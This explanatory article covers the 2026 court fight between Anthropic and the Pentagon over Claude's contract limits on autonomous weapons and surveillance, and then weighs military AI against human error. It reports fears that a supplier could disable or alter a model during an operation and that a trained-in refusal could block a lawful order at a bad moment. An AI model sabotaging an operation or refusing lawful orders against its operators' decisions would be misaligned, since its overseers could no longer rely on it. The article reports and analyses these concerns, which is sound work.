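Anthropic and the US government went to court over a contract for the military's use of Claude. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for a wide range of work, including intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead.

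Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. It also said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop the two restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use an emergency law to compel it to provide Claude without them.

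Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. An internal memo warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The memo cited questions that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the Maduro raid. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

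Two courts then reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or similar subversion | Manipulating a product so that it may fail its user, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's influence | It cannot reach a model after delivery | It shapes each new version through training |
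| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the label | Upheld the other label, 2–1 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that once the Pentagon has a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what Pentagon staff ask it. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

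The order also cites government behaviour that was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that a contract deal was "very close". The government was later discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that they were irrelevant under the broader law. It answered the point about static models by saying that the Pentagon needs new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, which an openly stated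 contract limit does not involve. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The dispute involves three kinds of control that are easy to confuse. Only the Pentagon can switch off a copy of Claude on its own systems, while decisions about how to train the next version belong to Anthropic alone. The two argued over the third kind, deciding what the model may be used for, where Anthropic had only a written promise. Because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a news report.

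That makes the fear of a remote off switch hard to justify, but the concern about training is stronger. Training a model to refuse certain orders gives citizens some protection against a government that breaks its own rules, but it also means the model may refuse a commander's lawful order at a bad moment. Every supplier that trains its own models has this influence. At a hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description would be just as true of a rival's model.

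Anthropic's position also had a practical weakness. A Pentagon official testified that the company had proposed that the military call it in real time to seek an exception to its limits. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute, which is too short for such a call. Democratic governments also have a strong claim to decide how their armed forces fight, and Anthropic agrees that military decisions belong to the government, not to companies. But as the California court said, a government can choose another supplier without labeling the first a security threat. Neither ruling decided whether private limits on military AI are wise.

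Both labels remain in dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

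### Whether machines could do better than people

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued for years that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot does not panic or want revenge and can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot first. Human mistakes in war give this argument some support. In October 2015, an American gunship crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. About a minute before firing, the crew had sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had it on a list of places not to attack, but nobody there noticed the match.

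A computer could have made that comparison almost instantly. It would have needed permission only to issue a warning, not to choose or attack anything, so this use of AI adds protection without taking control from anyone. This is probably the most convincing argument for military AI, and it is separate from the argument for faster targeting.

The evidence on precision is more mixed. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, or less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since, and the software may now be more accurate than the soldiers. Tanks are a fair test because someone can go and check what the target was. Membership of an armed group is much harder to verify, so an army may never learn how often a system like Lavender is wrong. Claims of precision therefore deserve more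 trust when the targets are missiles and vehicles than when they are people whom software has picked out from their data.

Machines can also have tighter limits than soldiers. For example, engineers can build a weapon that attacks only radars, inside one valley, for 20 minutes. But people choose those limits and can set them too broadly. The Patriot's classification rules covered radar-homing missiles from all over the world, when the crews needed rules for the ones Iraq had.

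AI systems can also keep better records than soldiers, who may forget what they saw or lie about it. But the records help only if someone independent can read them. The Pentagon's version of Claude records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores, so the Pentagon is left to check its own conduct. If Israel's targeting software logged when officers opened and approved each name, the army could largely settle the dispute over whether they spent only about 20 seconds reviewing each one by publishing the times.
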